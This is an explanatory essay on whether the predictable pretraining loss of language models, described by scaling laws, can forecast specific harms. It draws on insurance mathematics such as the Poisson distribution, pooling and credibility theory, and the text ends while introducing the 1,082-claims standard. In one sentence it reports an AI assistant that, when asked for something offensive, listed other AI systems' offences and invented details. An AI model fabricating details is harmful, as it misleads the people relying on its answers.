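# Can a predictable average loss forecast specific harms? Insurance mathematics and the scaling laws of language models

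## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers first pretrain it, which means training it to predict a very large body of writing. In post-training, they train it further towards the behaviour they want, often by reinforcement learning, in which the program generates answers and the ones that earn more reward become more likely. As pretraining grows in scale, the model's average prediction error falls along a curve so regular that developers can estimate a large model's error before training it.

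Insurers also work with averages. If one house in a thousand burns in an ordinary year, a company that insures 100,000 houses can expect about a hundred fires next year and set its premiums accordingly, even though it cannot tell which houses will burn. If a language model's average error is predictable, can it be used to forecast what a particular model will be able to do, how often it will produce harmful text, or when someone will misuse it?

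Developers now have a practical reason to ask this question. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by a measure of average prediction error and use it to inform shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit on development.

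### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and their texts averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one.

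To score the model, researchers use text that they kept out of training. At each position, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these numbers over the text is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.

Suppose that a held-out text begins "The insurer paid" and goes on with three more tokens.

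| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| claim | 1/8 | 2.079 |
| . | 1/4 | 1.386 |

The average of the last column is 1.386 nats, and the exponential of 1.386 is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model did as well, on average, as one that divided its probability equally among four tokens at each step, including the correct one. If the model had given "claim" a probability of 1/1000, the loss would have risen to about 3.0 and the perplexity to 20, because one badly predicted token can raise the average sharply in a short text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero and a perplexity of one.

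Pachocki treats perplexity and cross-entropy loss as equivalent because each can be calculated from the other. Some publications give the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. In practice, researchers average the loss over far more than three tokens. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million for their test. The loss describes the model at the end of pretraining. Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and to act as helpful and harmless assistants.

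### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives loss as a function of model size, data or computing power. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with the Transformer design, which most current language models use. The smallest had 768 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest had 1.5 billion. When only model size limited performance, the loss followed a power law, in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076. Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. At a given total size, the depth and width of the network hardly affected the loss.

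Such a curve cannot run down to zero, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly, and Kaplan and colleagues noted that their trends must flatten somewhere. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the floor into the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training.
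- E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, even with perfect training.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

The five constants E, A, B, α and β come from experiments, not theory. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and recorded N, D and the final loss of each run. They then searched for the five values that brought the logarithm of the formula's loss closest to the logarithm of the observed loss across all the runs, with a penalty that kept a few odd runs from dominating the fit. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters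 shrinks the second term by about a fifth, doubling the data shrinks the third by slightly less, and neither affects the first.

To extrapolate, one puts a larger model's N and D into the formula. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens of training text, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Roughly the same computing power could train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues built this smaller model and named it Chinchilla. It predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts they compared from a public text collection. This was a real test of the method, since one of their three ways of estimating the best model size relied on runs that used at most about a two-hundredth of Gopher's computing power.

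The same history gives reason to be cautious about extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues both had smooth curves, but they reached different conclusions about how to use more computing power. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the training text 1.8 times longer, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have enlarged both by a factor of a little over three. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the earlier work used the same schedule for the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training) for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Many of its models were also very small, and the relation between computing power and the lowest achievable loss bends slightly as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues saw that bend in their own data but left it out of their fit.

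Later work has kept the formula but narrowed the claims for it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five constants, but only to the best run found for each combination of N and D, so the curve describes only well-tuned training. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), which offers a rival method, found that the formula predicts the loss of larger models from smaller ones poorly, and that the predictions get worse as the gap in computing power widens.

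Forecasting the loss for a given year is harder still. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after February 2026 by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This change is consistent with the formula, which contains model size and data but no dates. Forecasting next year's loss therefore also requires forecasting next year's budgets and training methods. "Predictable loss" means that researchers can estimate the loss closely given the size of the model, the amount of data and a training recipe much like the one behind the fitted runs, though less closely the further they extrapolate.

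### Predictable loss, unpredictable particulars

Even in this conditional form, the regularity is very useful to a developer, who can usually afford to train a model of the largest size only once. A scaling law lets the developer estimate the cost beforehand. It also helps expose faults, since a larger model that does no better than a smaller one probably has a bug in its training. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) list these uses in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* and argue that they drive companies to build ever larger models. The paper is also the classic statement of the limits of this predictability. It argues that large generative models combine a predictable loss on a broad body of text with specific capabilities, inputs and outputs that nobody can predict.

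Loss falls predictably with scale, and lower loss is associated, on average, with better scores on many downstream tasks, which are tests of specific abilities such as arithmetic or programming. Ganguli and colleagues add in a footnote that smooth progress in general does not imply smooth progress on any particular task. One task covers a tiny part of the distribution of text a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the whole distribution shifts slowly. They give examples from arithmetic, language understanding and programming in which scores stayed low over a wide range of model sizes and then jumped.

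Inputs are unpredictable because users can type anything. The fantasy role-playing game *AI Dungeon* used an adapted version of the language model GPT-3, and players soon found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked. Outputs vary even for the same input. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an AI assistant to tell them something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and made up some of the details.

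They explain how the two halves fit together by comparing a model with the weather. Daily weather is less predictable than seasonal averages because individual data points can vary much more than broad averages. A forecaster may know that July will be warmer than April without knowing whether it will rain on the 14th. Kaplan and colleagues had already made a similar comparison with the economy, where no one can tell from smooth overall growth which particular technologies are behind it.

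These comparisons show that an average can be smooth even when individual outcomes are erratic. They do not show how erratic any given outcome is, and some harmful properties of models also change smoothly. In experiments by Ganguli and colleagues, for example, the toxicity of generated text, meaning rude or disrespectful language, rose smoothly with model size.

### The insurance argument

Someone may accept all this and still think the conclusion too gloomy. Insurers face individual events as erratic as any, and they forecast them well enough to stay in business. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

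1. Researchers can forecast the aggregate loss of a language model.
2. Insurers forecast rare events, which nobody can predict one by one, from well-fitted aggregates.
3. A generative model resembles an insurer's pool in the ways that matter. (A pool is a collection of risks whose losses the insurer adds together and forecasts as a whole.)
4. Therefore developers can forecast the harms that a generative model will cause.

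The first premise rests on scaling laws, under the conditions just described. The second rests on long records of claims and on the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent draws with a common finite mean approaches that mean. The argument depends mostly on the third. The resemblance looks strong at first. A widely used model answers an enormous number of queries, and each query exposes somebody to a small chance of harm, much as each year of a policy exposes the insurer to a small chance of a claim. Harmful answers, like fires, are also rare.

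The shared vocabulary makes the resemblance look closer than anyone has yet shown it to be. An insurer's loss is money paid out after a fire or an accident, while a model's loss is an average of logarithms of probabilities. "Aggregate" likewise means the average error over a body of text in the first premise and a total of claims in the second. The argument is valid only if the third premise also covers this difference, so that an average of prediction errors can be used to forecast harms as a record of claims is used to forecast fires.

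A more modest version of the claim is that developers can forecast how many harms will occur per million queries or per year, but not which queries or users will be involved. The weather comparison does not count against this version, because its defenders can reply that they are forecasting the season and not the day. But a good forecast of the summer's mean temperature does not give the number of hailstorms. Similarly, the modest version still needs either an account of how the number of harms depends on the average loss that scaling laws describe, or a separate record of the harms themselves.

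### Four things to forecast

"Forecasting harms" can mean several things, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one kind of forecast with evidence for another. The table distinguishes four things a forecast might predict. The figures in its second and third rows are hypothetical.

| Target | An example of a forecast | How one would check it |
|---|---|---|
| A model's loss | A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens will reach a loss of 1.94 | Measure the loss on held-out text |
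| Its score on a named task | The model will get 60% of a set of three-digit additions right | Give it the test and mark the answers |
| The frequency of a kind of harm | Next month, 20 in every million conversations will contain a dangerously wrong dose of a medicine | Count such answers in a large sample of conversations |
| A single event | In March, a certain person will use the model to break into a certain hospital's network | Wait and see |

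Each row depends on facts that the rows above it leave out. A score depends on how the examiners word and mark the questions and, for a finished product, on post-training, which happens after the developer measures the pretraining loss. The frequency of a harm also depends on what people ask, how often they ask it, and which safeguards are in place between the model and the user. A single act of misuse requires a person with a motive and an opportunity, so it depends mostly on factors outside the model.

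The positions described so far cover different rows. Ganguli and colleagues accept the first, deny that the second follows from it for any particular task, and consider single outputs hard to foresee. Their toxicity result concerns a quantity close to the third. The full insurance argument moves from the first row to the third and fourth without distinguishing them, while its modest version stops at the third.

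The fourth row also differs from the others in what evidence can count against a forecast. If a forecaster gives the hospital break-in a one-in-a-thousand chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been sound. Testing it would require gathering many one-in-a-thousand forecasts and checking whether about one in a thousand came true, which means treating the break-in as a member of some larger group.

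## What an insurer can forecast from a pool of independent risks

Insurers routinely group events, and they can check a forecast for a whole pool by counting the claims at the end of the year. The forecast's accuracy depends mainly on how many claims the company expects.

Suppose each policy has a probability of 0.001 of producing a claim in a given year and can produce at most one. The claims are independent, so a fire at one address does not change the chance of a fire at any other. Suppose also, for now, that the company knows this probability exactly.

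### The law of large numbers

The law of large numbers concerns the average of n independent draws from one distribution with a finite mean. For any positive margin, however small, the probability that this average differs from the mean by more than the margin approaches zero as n grows. If each policy is scored 1 when it produces a claim and 0 when it does not, the average score is the share of policies with a claim, and its mean is 0.001.

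Jacob Bernoulli proved the first version of the law of large numbers, published posthumously in 1713. Seneta (2013), in *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*, points out that Bernoulli also calculated how many trials are enough, a less familiar part of the theorem. In his example, 30 of the 50 items in an urn are of one kind, and someone draws items one at a time, putting each back. His formula requires about 25,500 draws to make the odds 1,000 to 1 that the observed share will fall within 1/50 of the true three-fifths. Pafnuty Chebyshev's sharper bound of 1846 reduced this to 12,242.

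A margin of error of 1/50 would be no use to a fire insurer if the true rate of fires is 1/1000, since even a forecast of no fires at all would fall within that margin. For a rare event, the error has to be small compared with the rate itself, and the law alone does not give the number of policies needed to achieve this.

If an insurer expects 100 claims in a year and receives 130, the expected number for the next year is still 100. The law of large numbers does not make good years compensate for bad ones. The 30 extra claims affect the long-run average less and less as more years are included in it.

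Houses differ in their chance of burning. In 1837 Siméon Denis Poisson proved a version of the law of large numbers for trials with different probabilities, in which the observed share comes close to the average of the individual probabilities. A company can therefore pool wooden houses with brick ones. But Seneta points out that this average may keep changing as the pool grows. If wooden houses make up a growing share of the pool, the average risk rises and claims rise with it, which is consistent with Poisson's theorem.

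### How far the count strays

The size of the likely error comes from the variance, which is the mean squared distance from the mean. A policy that scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, so the number of claims from n policies has a mean of np and a variance of np(1 − p). The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Dividing it by the mean gives the relative spread:

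√(np(1 − p)) / np = √((1 − p) / np) ≈ 1/√(np)

The last step holds for rare claims, because 1 − p is then almost 1.

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Chance of no claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% | practically zero |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | practically zero |

The quantity under the root is the expected number of claims, so the relative spread can be wide even in a large pool if claims are rare. For a peril that strikes one policy in a million each year, the company would need 100 million policies to bring the relative spread down to 10%.

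The central limit theorem describes the shape of the spread. If n independent quantities share a distribution with a finite variance, their total, minus its mean and divided by its standard deviation, follows the bell-shaped normal distribution more and more closely as n grows. Versions for quantities with different distributions also require, roughly, that no single quantity supply much of the total variance. Abraham de Moivre found the special case for counts in 1733, and his result shows that Bernoulli's urn example requires only about 6,500 draws. With 100,000 policies, the number of claims falls between 90 and 110 in about seven years out of ten, and between 80 and 120 in about nineteen out of twenty.

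A company that did not trust the normal curve could use an inequality that Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Chebyshev proved in the nineteenth century. The probability that a quantity differs from its mean by at least a given distance is at most its variance divided by the square of that distance. This holds for any distribution with a finite variance, but the bound is much looser than the normal estimate. For 100,000 policies, it guarantees only that the count will differ from the mean by 20 or more in at most a quarter of years, when the true figure is about 5%.

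Even the company with 10 million policies could expect to identify only about ten of next year's 10,000 claimants if it drew 10,000 names at random.

In practice the company must also estimate the rate from its own records, which is the problem Bernoulli set out to solve. Suppose it has insured 100,000 houses for five years and paid 500 claims. The estimated rate is 0.001 claims per house per year, but the five-year total has a standard deviation of about 22, or 4.5 claims a year. The variance of the forecast error for next year is therefore about 120, with 100 from chance in next year's claims and 20 from the uncertain estimate. This raises the standard deviation from 10 claims to about 11. With only one year of records, it would be about 14.

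### Small counts and the Poisson distribution

With 1,000 policies the company expects one claim, and the normal curve is a poor guide, because it is symmetrical and the number of claims cannot fall below zero. Poisson found an approximation that suits this case. Write λ for the expected number of claims, np. The chance that no policy produces a claim is (1 − λ/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λ) as n grows while λ stays fixed. The other probabilities follow in turn: the chance of k + 1 claims is roughly the chance of k claims multiplied by λ/(k + 1). This gives

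P(k claims) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

For λ = 1, the chance is 36.8% for no claims, 36.8% for one, 18.4% for two and 8.0% for three or more. The exact chance of no claims among 1,000 policies is 0.999 to the thousandth power, or 36.77%, which is very close to the approximation. A company this small can estimate these odds well but can hardly predict how many claims it will receive.

The Poisson distribution has a single parameter, λ, which is both its mean and its variance. Comparing the variance of real counts with their mean is therefore an easy test of fit. If the variance is much larger, either the events are not independent or the rate is not constant.

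### Deaths by horse-kick in the Prussian army

The best-known test of the formula is in an 1898 book by Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, a statistician who taught actuarial studies at Strasbourg. Hertz, in *Bortkiewicz, Ladislaus von*, credits the book with the first account and application of the distribution since Poisson. But Sheynin (2008), in *Bortkiewicz’ Alleged Discovery*, notes that Antoine Augustin Cournot had already recommended the distribution for actuarial calculations, and that Simon Newcomb had used it in 1860 to find the chance that stars scattered over the sky would lie close together. Sheynin agrees that Bortkiewicz made it generally known.

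Bortkiewicz used the number of soldiers killed by horse-kicks in each of 14 army corps in each year from 1875 to 1894. He excluded four corps with an unusual make-up. The remaining ten had 122 deaths over twenty years, or 200 corps-years, an average of 0.61 deaths per corps-year. The observed counts below come from the University of York's *LaTeX source for Bortkiewicz on horse-kicks*, which transcribes and translates the passage. The fitted counts come from the formula with λ = 0.61.

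| Deaths in one corps in one year | Corps-years observed | Corps-years fitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 108.7 |
| 1 | 65 | 66.3 |
| 2 | 22 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.1 |

The transcription's fitted values for one death and four deaths, 66.8 and 0.5, look like misprints. The variance of the observed counts is also 0.61, as the formula requires.

The table shows that the formula has the right shape, but not that anyone could have forecast the deaths, because λ comes from the same counts that the formula then fits. But a forecast based on the first ten years would have done well. In the ten corps, 59 men died between 1875 and 1884. Forecasting the same number for the next ten years, give or take about 11, would have been close to the actual total of 63. Single years were much less regular, with 12 deaths in 1890 and only 2 in 1894.

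Modern tests mostly support the fit. *On new tests for the Poisson distribution based on empirical weight functions* (2024) applied 14 statistical tests to the horse-kick deaths, and nine did not reject the Poisson distribution at the 10% level. The other five rejected it, but all 14 tests used the same data, so these rejections are not five separate pieces of evidence.

A more serious reservation is that a changing rate would hardly have shown in counts this small. Wilhelm Lexis, who had taught Bortkiewicz, judged the stability of a series by a ratio he called Q, the observed standard deviation divided by the one expected if the underlying probability were constant. A Q well above 1 points to a changing probability. Sheynin explains that Q in Bortkiewicz's main formula depends on the number of trials behind each count and moves towards 1 as that number falls. Bortkiewicz conceded in 1904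 that moderate numbers obscure real changes in the rate.

If the danger from horses had varied by about 20% from one corps-year to another, the variance of the counts would have risen only from 0.61 to about 0.625, far too little to detect in 200 observations. In a pool that expects 10,000 claims, a 20% change in the rate changes the expected count by 2,000, twenty times the ordinary spread. The close fit therefore supports the formula for small counts but is weak evidence that the rate held steady.

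### Why a larger pool still needs capital

Insurance claims vary in size as well as number. Anderson and Brown (2005), in *Risk and Insurance*, a study note for trainee actuaries, give the example of 100 car owners. Each has a 20% chance of one accident in a year, and an accident costs 500, 5,000 or 15,000 with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. A single owner's expected loss is 750, and the standard deviation is 2,442, more than three times the expected loss. For all 100 owners together, the expected loss is 75,000 and the standard deviation is 24,418, about a third of the expected loss. For the number of accidents alone, the standard deviation would be 20% of the expected number; the figure for total losses is higher because repair bills vary.

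In the example, the insurer charges each owner 975, which is 30% above the expected loss. Even if the insurer spent none of the extra on expenses, claims would exceed premiums in about 18% of years, by the normal approximation. With 10,000 such customers, the same 30% margin would cover total claims more than nine standard deviations above the expected amount.

Even a very large insurer still has risk. The economist Paul Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, called the belief that size eliminates it a fallacy of large numbers. He pointed out that a company that insures twice as many ships also doubles the range of its possible losses. The standard deviation of the total loss grows too, but only with the square root of the number of policies. The fire example shows this if every claim costs $200,000.

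| Policies | Expected total | Standard deviation of the total | The same, per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200 |
| 100,000 | $20 million | $2 million | $20 |
| 10 million | $2 billion | $20 million | $2 |

To survive a year two standard deviations worse than expected, the company needs $4 million beyond its expected claims if it has 100,000 policies ($40 per policy), and $40 million if it has 10 million ($4 per policy). As the company adds policies, its forecast of the average claim improves, but the possible error in the total it has to pay gets larger.

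Samuelson argued that safety comes less from adding risks than from dividing them among more people. If the owners of a shipping insurer sell half their shares to new partners, each dollar invested carries the same risk as before, but each owner has less at stake. He illustrated the mistake of relying on adding risks with a lunch companion who refused to bet on one coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100, but offered to take a hundred such bets. A hundred tosses would almost certainly leave the man ahead, but he could lose $10,000. Samuelson proved that anyone who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to, must also refuse the series. Such a person would decline the last toss, so a hundred tosses would be no better than ninety-nine, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier toss in turn.

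Economists still argue about how widely the theorem applies. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, showed that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with maximising expected utility, and common. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, describes examples by Ross and others in which a person turns down one gamble but rationally accepts many. These examples do not contradict Samuelson's proof, because his condition covers every level of wealth in the range, and he warned against applying it to people whose attitude to the single bet changes as they become richer. The dispute is about which risks a rational person would accept and does not affect the arithmetic of the insurer's total.

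Pooling can make an insurer's ruin very unlikely but not impossible, however large the pool. Most insurers cannot ask their customers for more money after a bad year, so they rely on shareholders for what HMRC's *GIM1130*, a page of the British tax authority's insurance manual, calls a "cushion of working capital". Regulators check that this capital is large enough.

### What the forecast relies on

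The forecast of 100 fires, give or take 10, depends on six conditions. Insurers also cover risks that fall somewhat short of these conditions, but Anderson and Brown note that they may then need to take special care or share the risk with other insurers.

1. The event has a definition. Two people who inspect the same house must be able to agree on whether the policy covers what happened to it. Anderson and Brown add that the policyholder should not be able to cause the loss or inflate its value.
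2. Someone has counted the exposure, which is the number of units that could suffer a loss. A hundred fires among 100,000 houses give a rate, while a hundred fires among an unknown number of houses do not.
3. The company has a record of past claims of the same kind. It forecasts fires from fires, in houses like the ones it now insures. Choosing the wrong record can be costly, and life insurers in France had to abandon one standard table of deaths for another after Bienaymé examined its accuracy in 1837.
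4. The claims are independent, at least nearly. The square-root rule depends on adding the variances of separate policies, and it understates the spread if one cause can produce many claims. Anderson and Brown's example is a row of neighbouring shops, which no insurer would want to cover all at once against fire.
5. The rate is stable, or changes in a way that the company can estimate. The law of large numbers ties this year's claims to this year's probabilities. It gives no assurance that next year's will be the same.
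6. The cost of a claim has a finite mean. If extremely large claims are common enough, no finite mean exists, and the average cost does not settle down however many claims the company pays. The square-root rule and the standard central limit theorem require a finite variance as well.

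## From the rate of a pool to one group, one member or an event never seen

An insurer that expects 100 fires among 100,000 houses has a rate for the whole pool. The owner of a wooden house beside a forest may want to know the chance that her house will burn. The insurer may have one rate for all houses, another for wooden houses and a third for houses near forests, and these rates will probably differ.

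### One person, many groups

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group in which an outcome's observed frequency is used as the probability of that outcome for one member. John Venn illustrated the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) with invented figures, in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. Both figures can be true, but an English person with consumption could not tell from them whether to go.

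Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss an example from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. The crowd includes ten boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99% if one treats him as a spectator, 10% as a scout and 33% as a Canadian. With these counts, Alfred must have paid, because otherwise the nine scouts and two Canadians who did would be eleven different people, and only ten people paid. If 20 people had paid, the counts would not settle whether he did.

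One reply, which Roth and Tolbert trace to Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable data exist. This works well when one class lies inside another, as wooden houses near forests lie inside the class of wooden houses. It gives no answer for Alfred, because neither the class of scouts nor the class of Canadians contains the other. It also needs a standard for reliable data, because a narrower class has members more like the person but fewer of them, and a class that matched the person in every respect would contain only that person. Wesley Salmon required a class so uniform that no further division would change the rate, but nobody can confirm that with a finite amount of data.

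Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that versions of the problem affect other informative accounts of probability as well as those that define it as frequency. He proposed treating every probability as relative to a condition, so "the chance that Alfred paid" is incomplete without a condition such as "given that he is a scout". He conceded that this leaves open which condition a person should rely on when making a decision.

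An insurer can set a price without answering that question. In *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1965), the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann wrote that each class of risks with the same observed record "should pay its own way", meaning that the premiums from the class must cover its claims, whatever the true chances of its members. Longley-Cook notes in *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* (1962) that actuaries realised early on that a mortality rate is only a group average. Nearly all life insurance calculations can still treat the rate as if it applied to each life.

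But the people who buy the policy must resemble the people whose claims set the rate. Suppose half the customers cost $50 a year on average and the other half $150, and the company charges everyone $100. If a rival can tell the halves apart and offers the cheaper customers a $60 policy, they will leave, and the company will be collecting $100 from people who cost it $150. The company therefore needs classes about as fine as the ones its competitors use, though it doesn't need to know anyone's true probability of a claim.

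Roth and Tolbert have a different reply for anyone who makes many predictions at once. Suppose models A and B each give every person a probability of dying this year. Both match the observed death rate in every group that anyone has checked, yet they differ by more than 5 percentage points for at least 5% of people. These people fall into two sets, those to whom A gives the higher probability and those to whom B does, and one of the sets must contain at least 2.5% of the population. The two models' averages for that set differ by more than 5 points, so at least one model must miss the set's actual death rate by more than 2.5 points. Correcting that model reduces its squared error. Since squared error cannot fall below zero, the corrections must eventually end, and by then the models differ by more than 5 points for fewer than 5% of people.

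In their illustration, this takes roughly 34,000 records. They conclude that the problem may have "limited bite" in insurance and medicine, although it remains unsolved for a single person. But their tolerance of 5 percentage points is too coarse for rare events. If the true rate is 0.1%, one model could give everyone a probability of zero and the other 4%, and the two models would still count as agreeing. A tolerance a hundred times finer could require up to ten million times as many records.

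### What an average leaves open about the groups within it

Suppose that 90,000 of the 100,000 houses are brick and 10,000 are wooden. The pool's rate gives one equation for two unknown rates:

0.9 × (brick rate) + 0.1 × (wooden rate) = 0.001

Many pairs of rates satisfy it.

| Fires in brick houses | Fires in wooden houses | Brick rate per 1,000 | Wooden rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
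| 45 | 55 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The pool's total does limit how high one group's rate can be. Wooden houses cannot have more than 100 fires between them, so their rate is at most 10 per 1,000, ten times the pool's. In general, a group's maximum rate is the pool's rate divided by the group's share of the pool, so the limit is higher for smaller groups. A group that makes up 1% of the pool could have up to a hundred times the average rate.

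Ecological inference is the attempt to calculate group rates from the averages of several pools. Suppose 10% of the houses in one town are wooden and the rest are brick, and the town has 1 fire per 1,000 houses. In a second town, 30% are wooden, the rest are brick, and there are 2 fires per 1,000. If wooden houses burn at the same rate in both towns, and so do brick ones, the rates must be 5.5 per 1,000 for wood and 0.5 for brick. But if the second town also has worse wiring, those rates are wrong, and one can't detect the error from the totals.

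The sociologist W. S. Robinson showed how badly this can go wrong in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). Among the 97 million people aged ten and over in the 1930 US census, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy across individuals was positive, at 0.118. But the correlation between the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents was −0.526 across the 48 states and −0.619 across the nine census divisions. Someone with only the regional figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other residents. The usual explanation is that immigrants had settled mostly in states where the native-born were unusually literate, so the assumption of equal rates everywhere failed.

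Robinson showed that regional totals don't determine how many people have two traits at once. New England had 6.7 million people, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Given those totals, the number who were both could have been anything from zero to 76,000. It was 4,000. A correlation between regions depends only on the totals, while a correlation between individuals also depends on how many people have both traits. The two correlations can differ greatly in size even when they have the same sign. For race and illiteracy, the correlation was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions.

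A team at the Harvard School of Public Health later reanalysed the study. According to Harvard Medical School, the team accepted the calculations but thought other researchers had read too much into them. Regional figures are still good evidence about regions.

### Blending a small group's record with the pool's

Actuaries estimate a group's claim rate by taking a weighted average of the group's own rate and the pool's. A small group's own rate is unreliable because its record is short. A town with 2,000 house-years of experience, for example, may have had six fires through bad luck alone. Actuaries call the weight on the group's own record its credibility, Z.

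Bühlmann derived the weight by least squares. Suppose an insurer covers many towns, each with an underlying fire rate μ that nobody can observe directly. Write m for the average of these rates and x for the rate recorded in one town over n house-years. The calculation uses two variances:

- s² is the variance of a single observation, one house for one year, around its own town's rate, averaged over all towns.
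- t² is the variance of the underlying rates from town to town.

The estimate for the town is Zx + (1 − Z)m, and its error is

Z(x − μ) + (1 − Z)(m − μ)

The first part comes from luck in the town's record and the second from the town's being unlike the average. They are uncorrelated, because luck averages out to zero whatever the town's underlying rate. The variance of x around μ is s²/n on average, so the expected squared error is

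Z²s²/n + (1 − Z)²t²

This is smallest when its derivative with respect to Z is zero, which happens when Zs²/n = (1 − Z)t². Solving for Z gives

Z = t² / (t² + s²/n) = n / (n + k), where k = s²/t²

The constant k is the amount of experience at which the town's record and the pool's average get equal weight. It is large when individual outcomes are noisy or when the towns are very similar.

Suppose the average rate is 1 fire per 1,000 house-years and the towns' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 per 1,000. Then s² is about 0.001, t² is 0.00000025 and k is about 4,000 house-years. For the town with six fires in 2,000 house-years, Z is 2,000/6,000, or one third. The town's own rate is 3 per 1,000, and the blended estimate is 1.67 per 1,000. Adding 4,000 imaginary house-years at the pool's rate to the town's record gives the same estimate, because the combined record is ten fires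 in 6,000 house-years. If the towns differed much less, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per 1,000, k would be about 100,000 house-years and the estimate would be only 1.04 per 1,000.

A single house's record has almost no credibility. Even if houses differed from one another as much as these towns do, a fifty-year record without a fire would get a weight of only 1.2%.

American casualty actuaries used a formula of this form long before anyone had proved it in general. They developed their methods in isolation from statisticians, as Mayerson notes in *A Bayesian View of Credibility* (1964). Bühlmann's proof does not depend on the shape of the distributions, but assumes that each group's risk stays the same over time. The formula also requires values for the two variances. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of the open textbook *Loss Data Analytics*, describes ways to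 estimate k from data and notes that actuaries sometimes choose it by judgement. A smaller k makes prices respond faster to new claims but also makes them less stable.

The formula gives the best straight-line estimate, which is not always the best estimate. Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, imagine a friend who picks one of 100 dice and rolls it. Sixty of the dice have four sides, thirty have six and ten have eight. For a single roll, s² is 2.15 and t² is 0.45, so Z is about 0.17. If the friend rolls a 5, the formula predicts an average of 3.35 for the next roll of the same die. But a four-sided die cannot show a 5, so the roll rules out sixty of the dice, which a straight-line formula cannot take into account. By Bayes' theorem, the odds are four to one that the die has six sides rather than eight, which makes the right prediction 3.7.

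Blending also biases the estimates for unusual groups. If a town's true rate is 3 per 1,000 and it has 2,000 house-years of records, the blended estimate will average 1.67, which is 44% too low. The actuary Arthur Bailey, whom Longley-Cook quotes, defended accepting this bias. He argued that because insurers set thousands of rates, they can let individual estimates be biased as long as a group of estimates is unbiased in total, which makes the errors smaller overall.

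### The standard of 1,082 claims

An older method first sets the number of claims a group needs before its record can be used on its own. The usual number is 1,082, which comes from choosing to require a 90% probability that the observed count falls within 5% of the expected count.

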